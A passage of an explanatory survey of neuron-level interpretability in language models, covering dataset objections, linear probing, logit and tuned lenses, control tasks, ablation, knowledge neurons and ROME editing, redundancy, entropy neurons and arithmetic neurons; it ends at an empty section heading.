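Four days after Tigges and colleagues published their results, testingthewaters (2026) objected on the forum LessWrong that the results depend entirely on the texts used to produce them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* argues that mechanistic interpretability was originally meant partly to discover and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour, and that explaining familiar behaviour on familiar text does little for that purpose. The writer asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and proposes as a standard that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn from reading the prompt.

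It lists five kinds of text that would make a better test:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment;
- gibberish made of random words and phrases;
- glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that provoke strange behaviour, such as "solidgoldmagikarp";
- system prompts, constitutions and other documents that training has given special emphasis;
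- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and other malicious requests.

testingthewaters reports no experiment on any of these, so the post gives a reason for doubt and does not demonstrate a failure. Earlier results make the doubt reasonable. The apparent meaning of BERT's units changed between Quora and Wikipedia, which are much closer to each other than either is to a jailbreak. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that even high-scoring descriptions might do very badly on unfamiliar text, since they only record a correlation.

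The Goodfire results partly answer the objection. The detection test does not help, because it compares text that makes a neuron fire with random text. Cammarata's audit does not help either, unless its corpus was full of such material. The inputs that a model wrote from the descriptions come closest to answering the objection, because they make neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens does, and the descriptions still hold. But these inputs extend patterns that the descriptions already contain. The danger for safety is that a neuron also responds to a second pattern that its description omits, which a model writing from that description would find only by chance.

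A larger and more varied corpus would cover some of the list. Choi and colleagues included a million real conversations with chatbots alongside web pages, which added requests that seldom appear in published text. However, they cut their passages to 95 tokens, including a standard opening of 30. If a neuron responds to a pattern established over several pages, they could not have found this with passages that short, however many they collected.

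The dead neurons in OPT are an extreme case of the same problem. Voita and colleagues could not rule out that these neurons respond to patterns too rare to occur in 20 million tokens. Such a neuron would have no top passages and no description, and a survey would class it as inactive unless the text included the right pattern. For neurons that do have descriptions, a direct test would be to fix the descriptions in advance, run the five kinds of text through the model, and count the strong activations that the descriptions failed to predict. Ablating the neuron in each of those cases would then show whether the unpredicted activation changes what the model does.

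## Probing neurons and layers for known properties

In probing, a researcher chooses a known property of a text, such as each word's part of speech or the language of a passage, labels many examples, and looks for the neurons or layers whose activations predict the labels. This reverses the process of reading a neuron's top passages, in which the researcher starts with the neuron and tries to name a property. Unlike a list of top passages, a probe takes account of weak activations as well as strong ones. However, a probe can only find properties that somebody thought to label.

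### Ranking neurons with a linear probe

Most studies use a linear probe, which learns one weight per neuron for each possible label. If z is the vector of activations for a word and θₗ is the vector of weights for label l, the probe gives that label the probability

P(l | z) = exp(θₗ · z) / Σₘ exp(θₘ · z)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Training changes only the weights θ and leaves the network itself alone.

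Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used these weights to rank neurons. They trained the probe by minimising

−Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The sum of logarithms penalises wrong labels. The λ₁ term adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero, so the probe relies on fewer neurons. The λ₂ term adds up their squares, which encourages the probe to share weight among neurons with similar activations instead of putting it all on one. The neuron with the largest absolute weight for a label ranks first for that label.

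Some early work probed recurrent networks for translation and language modelling, where the "neurons" were coordinates of the hidden state, so the results bear on transformers only indirectly. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) later extended this kind of analysis to pre-trained language models.

In the translation model, the probe identified English parts of speech with 93.5 percent accuracy. Setting all but the top-ranked 10 percent of neurons to zero reduced this to 69.8 percent, and keeping only the bottom 10 percent reduced it to 15.8 percent. But when Dalvi and colleagues trained a new probe on each group alone, accuracy was 89.1 percent for the top group and 80.6 percent for the bottom. The top-ranked neurons were therefore more informative, but even the bottom 10 percent carried a lot of information about part of speech. Much of that information may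 just be the identity of the word, because guessing each word's most common part of speech is right 91.6 percent of the time.

The probe relied on far fewer neurons for some properties than for others. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many top neurons made up 25 percent of the probe's weight for each label. It took a couple of neurons for the months of the year, fewer than ten for the end of a sentence, and several dozen for nouns and verbs.

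### A property that needs two neurons

A property can be easy to read from two neurons together and almost impossible to read from either one alone. Suppose neuron B's activation equals the text's formality on a scale from 1 to 10. Neuron A's activation is the same number, plus 0.5 if the current noun is plural and minus 0.5 if it is singular.

| Formality | Neuron A, plural noun | Neuron A, singular noun | Neuron B |
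|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The difference A − B is 0.5 for every plural and −0.5 for every singular, so a linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. If all 20 combinations are equally common, a guess based on B alone is right half the time, and the best guess based on A alone is right in 11 cases out of 20, or 55 percent. Only the extreme values of A, 0.5 and 10.5, are unambiguous. A value of 1.5, for example, could mean a plural in very informal text or a singular in slightly more formal text.

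A method that scores neurons one at a time would discard neuron B, although the probe needs it to subtract formality from neuron A. Because this is B's only role, its large weight in the probe does not show that it represents grammatical number.

Other combinations of neurons carry information that a linear probe cannot fully recover, so its failure does not prove that the information is missing. Suppose a property holds when exactly one of two neurons is active, and all four on-off combinations are equally common. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the property, and a linear probe on both can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four.

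### Limiting the probe to a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited each probe to k neurons from one layer and measured how its performance changed with k. If a probe performs well with one neuron, that neuron tracks the property by itself. If performance rises steeply as k goes from one to several, the property depends on a combination of neurons.

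Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues first made a shortlist of neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property. For small k, they then used an optimisation method that provably finds the best subset of the shortlist. For larger k, up to 256, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. The shortlist makes the search practical, but it could exclude a neuron like B, whose average activation is the same for singulars and plurals.

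"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed MLP neurons for over 100 properties, including languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, and scored the probes by F1. It used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained by EleutherAI on the same data.

The clearest single neurons tracked the context of a whole passage. One responded to French text, and another responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use it. In the smallest model, setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French passages by 8 percent on average and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, doing the same to one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so a neuron in a large model can track a property very well and still have little effect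 by itself.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked in early layers for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security", which mean something different from either word alone. They found many neurons that separated a compound almost perfectly from other pairs containing just one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also activated for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

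No single neuron responded only to "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations was higher for that phrase than for nearly all other text. Each neuron also responds to a different set of other phrases, so few phrases activate all three. This is some of the most direct evidence for superposition in a real language model. The neurons' weights also suggested that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

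On average, probes needed fewer neurons per property in larger models, but the trend varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew, while results for part of speech and compound words hardly changed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models acquire neurons for rarer properties but also split broad properties among more specific neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for capitalised text, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A probe for capitalised text would then need more neurons in the larger model.

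A probe may need several neurons to detect a property even without superposition. For example, a probe for athletes might combine neurons for different sports, each with a clear meaning. A researcher can check for this, because only one of those neurons would activate for any given athlete. This check doesn't work for a property such as being a living female soccer player, because separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer" would all activate together.

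A high score for a single neuron can also mislead. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the counterexamples to lower the score. Gurnee and colleagues also say they cannot prove that even the French neuron has a single meaning, because it might respond to something too rare to appear in their sample. All seven models have ungated neurons and the same training data, so the patterns may not hold in current gated models.

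### The order of BERT's layers

Researchers can also probe the whole residual stream at each depth to find out where a property becomes readable. The best-known study of this kind, by Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, covered eight linguistic tasks in BERT. To locate each task, they trained a series of probes, with each probe having access to one more layer than the last. If Δₗ is the improvement in score from adding layer l, then

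expected layer = Σ l × Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

For instance, if layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 5 adds 3 and layer 10 adds 1, the expected layer is (6 + 15 + 10) / 10 = 3.1. They also gave a single probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and recorded which layers received the most weight.

Both measures put part of speech first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical links between words, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This order resembles the sequence of steps in older, hand-designed language software. Information about grammar tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across more layers.

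The two measures gave different depths, however. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixture gave most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to easy examples that can be solved with shallow cues. The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a place. The probes labelled it as an organisation, meaning the team, only after they had identified it as the thing being "smoked".

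Later work makes the order of features across layers less certain. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a study by He and colleagues that found grammatical information throughout GPT-2's layers, and another by Niu and colleagues that attributes some apparent layer effects to word position and training dynamics. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites evidence that newer models such as Llama and OLMo move from surface features to abstract ones earlier than older models do.

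Even a reliable order would not show how the network computes the property. A probe that succeeds at layer 12 may depend on something layer 3 added to the residual stream. The probe also can't separate attention's contribution from that of thousands of neurons, or identify which later components use the result. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) adds that this kind of probing does not explain why particular layers specialise in particular properties.

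### Decoding layers into words

The logit lens is a way to examine layers without any labels. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced it by applying GPT-2's final decoding step to the residual stream at earlier layers. If h is the residual stream after some layer, U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's last rescaling step, then

logit lens(h) = U · norm(h)

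The result is a score for every token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then got closer to the final answer. After "an aut", for example, an intermediate layer's top guess continued the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers corrected this to "autoregressive".

nostalgebraist warns that the logit lens shows only part of what the activations contain. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers, although the model must have stored some information about the first.

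The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this often fails. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the current token. The lens also systematically favoured some words over others. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

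tuned lens(h) = U · norm(Ah + b)

The tuned lens uses a matrix A and a vector b, trained to make its output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicted text much better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Removing the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens tended to have a large effect on the model's output, which is evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses.

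Training the lens to match the final prediction has a drawback, because the lens may learn to guess the answer from clues that the model has not yet put together. In July 2026, Anthropic reported this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When a task required unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output. Anthropic's alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces A with the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the final layer:

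J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers many texts and includes both the current position and later ones. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers, though neither word appeared in the output.

The Jacobian lens can express part of the residual stream as a few words, but that part accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations, so word-based readings leave out most of what a layer contains. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method on GPT-2, so it may not work equally well on all models.

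### Control tasks and random networks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of revealing what the network represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed testing for this with random labels. For part of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

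selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results below come from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may simply reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

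This also points to a weakness of the control task. Its labels depend only on the word, so a network that represents word identity clearly will raise the control score even if the probe is simple. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48 percent on the control task. That score made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

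Barez and colleagues still describe control tasks as a baseline for judging probes, and newer studies adapt them to test for the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. For its controls, the study shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

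Another check is to keep the labels and randomise the network's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly weighted copies. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. When predicting part of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing, the usual baseline.

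The other layers may still contain information about part of speech, since much of it is available from the words alone and survives random layers. But the test shows that a probe can score highly without detecting anything the network learned to compute. Many accuracies in older layer-by-layer studies therefore need the same test before they can support claims about where the computation happens.

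A probe may also depend on quirks of its training examples, which testing it on a different dataset can help reveal. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise grammatical sentences in one benchmark, then tested them on artificially generated examples. The probes reached about 99 percent accuracy in six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. This is good evidence that the signal is not specific to one dataset, although it does not show that the models use it.

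### Readable neurons and useful neurons

Studies that rank neurons usually judge the ranking by how well a probe performs on the top few neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They tested different pairings of rankings and probes on multilingual BERT, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. The neurons they studied were coordinates of the residual stream, but the same problem applies to MLP neurons.

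In almost half of the combinations, top-ranked neurons gave better results than random ones, and random ones gave better results than the lowest-ranked, as expected. In the others, one probe performed better with randomly ordered or even reverse-ordered neurons than a different probe did with its own top-ranked neurons. One of the probes memorised words especially well, which improved its accuracy without improving its ranking.

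Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model used the neurons. They moved the values of selected neurons from their average for one label towards their average for another, and checked whether the predicted word changed only in that respect, as when "makes" becomes "made". In most cases the most effective ranking was the simplest, which compared each neuron's average activation between labels without using a probe. This ranking usually did worse than the others when the test was how well a probe could read the property. The neurons that are best for reading a property are therefore not always the ones that matter most to the model's output.

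A similar gap can appear between a model's internal representations and its answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* found that, on complex analogies, probes could sometimes recover information that the model did not provide when prompted.

The result also depends on how researchers intervene. For Spanish gender in layer 2 of multilingual BERT, shifting the top 50 neurons from the simple ranking produced the intended change in 37 percent of words. Setting those neurons to zero never produced it and caused errors in only 1 percent of words. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the layer's 768 coordinates without affecting the output. Other coordinates may carry the same information, so a model can tolerate losing a neuron's signal even when it would respond to an opposite one.

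## Switching neurons off and reading what they write

A neuron that tracks a property of the text may only be active alongside the neurons that affect the model's output. To test this, a researcher can change the neuron's activation and rerun the model with the same text and weights, so that any difference in the output comes from that change.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 over a set of subtraction problems and reaches 3.2 on "226 − 68 =". Zero ablation lowers the activation to 0, while mean ablation lowers it only to 3.0. If the model's answer survives mean ablation but not zero ablation, the answer depends on the neuron being on, but the neuron carries little information about this particular problem. The choice of texts for the average also matters. An average over subtraction problems preserves whatever the neuron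 contributes to subtraction in general, such as a push towards numbers, while an average over web pages may remove it.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found 17 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that ranked among the five most important in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts. Zeroing one of them would probably damage many predictions, so it would reveal little about any specific behaviour. Shilov and colleagues left these neurons on when they zeroed others.

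Researchers can also ablate a group of neurons to test whether the model needs it, or ablate everything else to test whether the group is enough on its own.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express individual facts. They used a version of BERT with 36,864 MLP neurons and had it fill in the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They tested 27,738 facts, with an average of about nine wordings for each.

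To score a neuron, they raised its activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value a. At each step they measured the slope of P, the probability of the right answer:

score = a × (average of ∂P/∂a over the steps)

With enough steps, this score equals the drop in P when the neuron goes to zero, even where the response curves.

For each wording, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20 percent as high as the top neuron. They then kept only those that recurred in at least about 70 percent of the wordings. They reasoned that a neuron that helps express the fact should matter however the question is worded, so this step should remove neurons for a particular phrase. They adjusted the 70 percent threshold until each relation, such as "capital of", had an average of two to five neurons per fact. The final average of 4.13 therefore comes largely from the procedure and does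 not measure how many neurons a fact needs.

Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons" on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, for example from 50 percent to about 35 percent. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31 percent. Neurons chosen only for their high activations had almost no effect in either test.

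The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Dai and colleagues also ran a more independent test on text from the web. They collected passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, then hid the answer. The knowledge neurons' activations averaged 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages collected for the subject alone. The neurons for Dublin as Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence stating that fact and hardly at all to one about enjoying Dublin as a famed city.

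Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4 percent of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never succeeded. To erase a whole relation, they set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Doing this for places of birth doubled the model's perplexity on that relation and raised it by only 1.1 percent on others. Doing it for places of work raised perplexity on other relations by 10.1 percent.

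Low damage to other facts is a good sign only if the target fact is suppressed. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), which extends the search to models that process images, compares several ways of choosing the neurons. The method that disturbed other knowledge least was also less effective at suppressing the target, which suggests that the neurons it chose had little to do with any specific fact.

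### Tracing facts to layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts at the level of layers and token positions. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
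3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one stored activation back.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. On average across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered as much as 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

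Meng and colleagues then restored early-layer activations while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The restoration lost its effect, so the early layers had been acting through the MLP layers after them. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME, which changes the second matrix of one MLP layer:

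new W₂ = W₂ + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the vector of activations of all the layer's neurons at the subject's last token. Λ is the direction the layer's output must move for the model to give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. C measures how the neurons' activations vary together on Wikipedia text and helps limit the damage to other facts. The edit shifts each neuron's output vector along Λ by a different amount. It treats a fact as tied to a pattern of activations across the whole layer, so its success does not show that a few knowledge neurons store the fact.

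ROME produced the desired answer for 99.8 percent of 10,000 facts, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so success on the original wording is a weak test. Meng and colleagues report that on a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and did not change answers about other subjects, while each of the other methods did worse on one or the other.

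*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best at the layer where causal tracing suggests a fact is stored. It used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and a related method usually edit, yet editing those layers still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to only 94.8 percent.

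ROME's average success score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same weak relationship when they used other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a goal that closely matches the conditions of tracing.

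They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the residual stream gathers at several others. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a normal run, which may differ from where an edit can force a different answer.

This matters for neurons because many studies validate a claim about a neuron by changing the neuron and checking that the behaviour changes. Such a test shows that the neuron can control the behaviour, but not that it normally does so or that changing another neuron would not have worked equally well. Hase and colleagues tested layers, short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for single neurons in current models.

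### Facts or word patterns

Knowledge neurons may also contain something less than knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that", and another with "these" and "those". The plural neuron met the method's criteria in every tested pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Switching it off also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search had not used those words.

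But the same ablation made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered rioting" is grammatical, though the word appears more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron's effect reflects which words tend to occur together, and that no grammatical rule fully describes it.

Switching off these neurons seldom changed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form. On the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 percent. Niu and colleagues also cite another group's tests on facts, in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

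ROME's edits were more reliable but narrow. After one edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", or regularities in how words appear together, and that these do not amount to knowledge.

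The conclusion depends partly on how consistent a model must be to count as knowing a fact. A model could store a fact separately for each direction in which people state it, so that editing one copy would not change the other. The failed edits are therefore better evidence about the edits than about the neurons. But Niu and colleagues have a strong case for using modest descriptions to label neurons. "Promotes words that go with plural nouns" fits their neuron better than "stores the rule for plural agreement".

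### Redundancy and compensation

Ablating one neuron at a time can make an important neuron look useless. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured damage with KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities stay the same. Removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 and changed the probability of the model's top word by 0.42 on average, but removing any one did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to redundant voting, since the other neurons still produce the result when one is missing.

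Ablating every neuron separately would make all six seem unimportant. Testing every pair is impractical because the model's 458,752 neurons form about 105 billion pairs. Researchers therefore need another method, such as attribution, to propose groups that they can then test by ablation.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablated neuron, an effect researchers often call self-repair. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 normally adds 2 to the logit of the correct word. A neuron in layer 20 adds 2 to the same logit, but only when the residual stream does not already promote that word. In a normal run, only the layer-10 neuron adds to the logit. When a researcher ablates it, the layer-20 neuron activates and the logit doesn't change, so the measured effect is zero.

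| Run | Layer-10 neuron | Layer-20 neuron | Total added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer-10 neuron ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablated, with layer 20 held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Redundant neurons are already active before the ablation, whereas compensating neurons change their activation in response. A researcher can tell them apart by holding later layers at their normal values, as in the last row of the table. This control shows the ablated neuron's direct contribution but blocks any useful effect it has through later layers, so it complements an ordinary ablation but cannot replace it.

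The choice of measure can hide an effect too. If the right word has a probability of 99.9 percent, lowering its logit by 2 still leaves it at about 99.3 percent, but the same reduction takes a word from 50 percent to about 12 percent. A small change in probability, or an unchanged top word, is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does nothing. This also weakens the objection that ablating Niu and colleagues' grammar neurons rarely changed the model's choice.

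### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons affect how certain the model is without favouring any particular word. Stolfo and colleagues (2024) identified such neurons and called them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

An entropy neuron's output vector lies mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, so it has little direct effect on the logits. But adding it makes the final residual stream vector longer. The model's last normalisation step divides that vector by a measure of its length, so the extra length makes the logits smaller. Suppose the only two candidate words have logits of 4 and 2, and the neuron's output doubles the vector's length. The logits become 2 and 1, and the leading word's probability falls from 88 to 73 percent, although it remains the top choice.

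Ranking the vocabulary by such a neuron's output vector gives a list of words with no useful meaning. A test that only checks whether the answer changes will often miss the neuron too. The neuron has a clear function, but finding it requires looking at the whole distribution and at the normalisation step.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is in general. These neurons shift the model's prediction towards or away from the one it would make with no context. They can respond to text on many subjects, so the passages that activate them most might suggest that they are polysemantic even though they have one general function.

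### Arithmetic with small sets of neurons

Arithmetic is a good test case because researchers can vary the input systematically and know every right answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations between prompts and found that the answer came mostly from MLP layers in the second half of the network.

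They then kept only the most important neurons in those layers and replaced the others with their average activations over arithmetic prompts. If s is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, they measured

faithfulness = (s with the chosen parts − s with every part ablated) / (s in the full model − s with every part ablated)

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. The other neurons' activations were replaced with their averages over arithmetic prompts, so these neurons could still contribute whatever is common to arithmetic. The result therefore concerns the neurons that distinguish one problem from another.

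Many of the important neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers in the problem, and their output vectors often supply information that later layers use. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit only slightly, but the combined effect of many neurons makes it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

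They automatically matched 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern. A match required an overlap of more than 60 percent between the prompts that activated the neuron and those that fitted the pattern, so the pattern may not describe the neuron perfectly. Around 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

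Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a smaller and more orderly group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. To answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months. It uses the same addition step for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Evidence for this comes from copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When the researchers copied the state for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across month questions, such transfers produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and never produced the name of a month. When the model had answered the month question incorrectly, 63 percent of transfers still gave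 the correct sum, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues found the neurons responsible by first locating the directions in the residual stream that carried the answer. They then picked the 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer, whose output vectors pointed strongly in those directions. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons are therefore necessary for most sums and nearly sufficient for the layer's part in the task.

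The neurons represent the sum as positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. Each neuron belongs to a cluster with one period, and the outputs of a cluster add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that circle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the positions of 22 and the neighbouring answer 23 on the main circles are as follows.

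| Period | Angle for 22 | Angle for 23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 72° |
| 10 | 72° | 108° | 36° |
| 20 | 36° | 54° | 18° |
| 100 | 79.2° | 82.8° | 3.6° |

The longest period could in principle identify every number below 100, but neighbouring numbers lie so close together that a small error would confuse them. The shorter periods separate these neighbours. Two neurons handle period 2, which distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and zeroing just these two moved probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

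Many of the neurons use the multiplication built into gated layers. In questions about hours, one neuron's gate product responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up product responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The neuron activates strongly only when both conditions hold, as in "six hours after 15:00". On the months, weekdays and hours questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between their gate and up products in this way.

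Shilov and colleagues provide some independent support. They ranked neurons by attribution on arithmetic prompts, and their top 40 included 61 to 93 percent of the neurons Feucht and colleagues had found, depending on the task. But when only the 28 neurons remained, the model lost accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues also do not explain how the model converts 14 into February, and they did not test subtraction of months or other models.

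The two arithmetic studies interpret the same kind of network differently. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular number features as one part of a larger collection of shortcuts, while Feucht and colleagues describe a reusable method of addition. The evidence is consistent with both, because a neuron that responds to even sums could count as a heuristic when examined alone and as one digit of a systematic code when examined with its cluster. In either case, researchers could explain these neurons only by relating what activates them to what they output, and by seeing how those outputs combine.

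### What a neuron adds to the output

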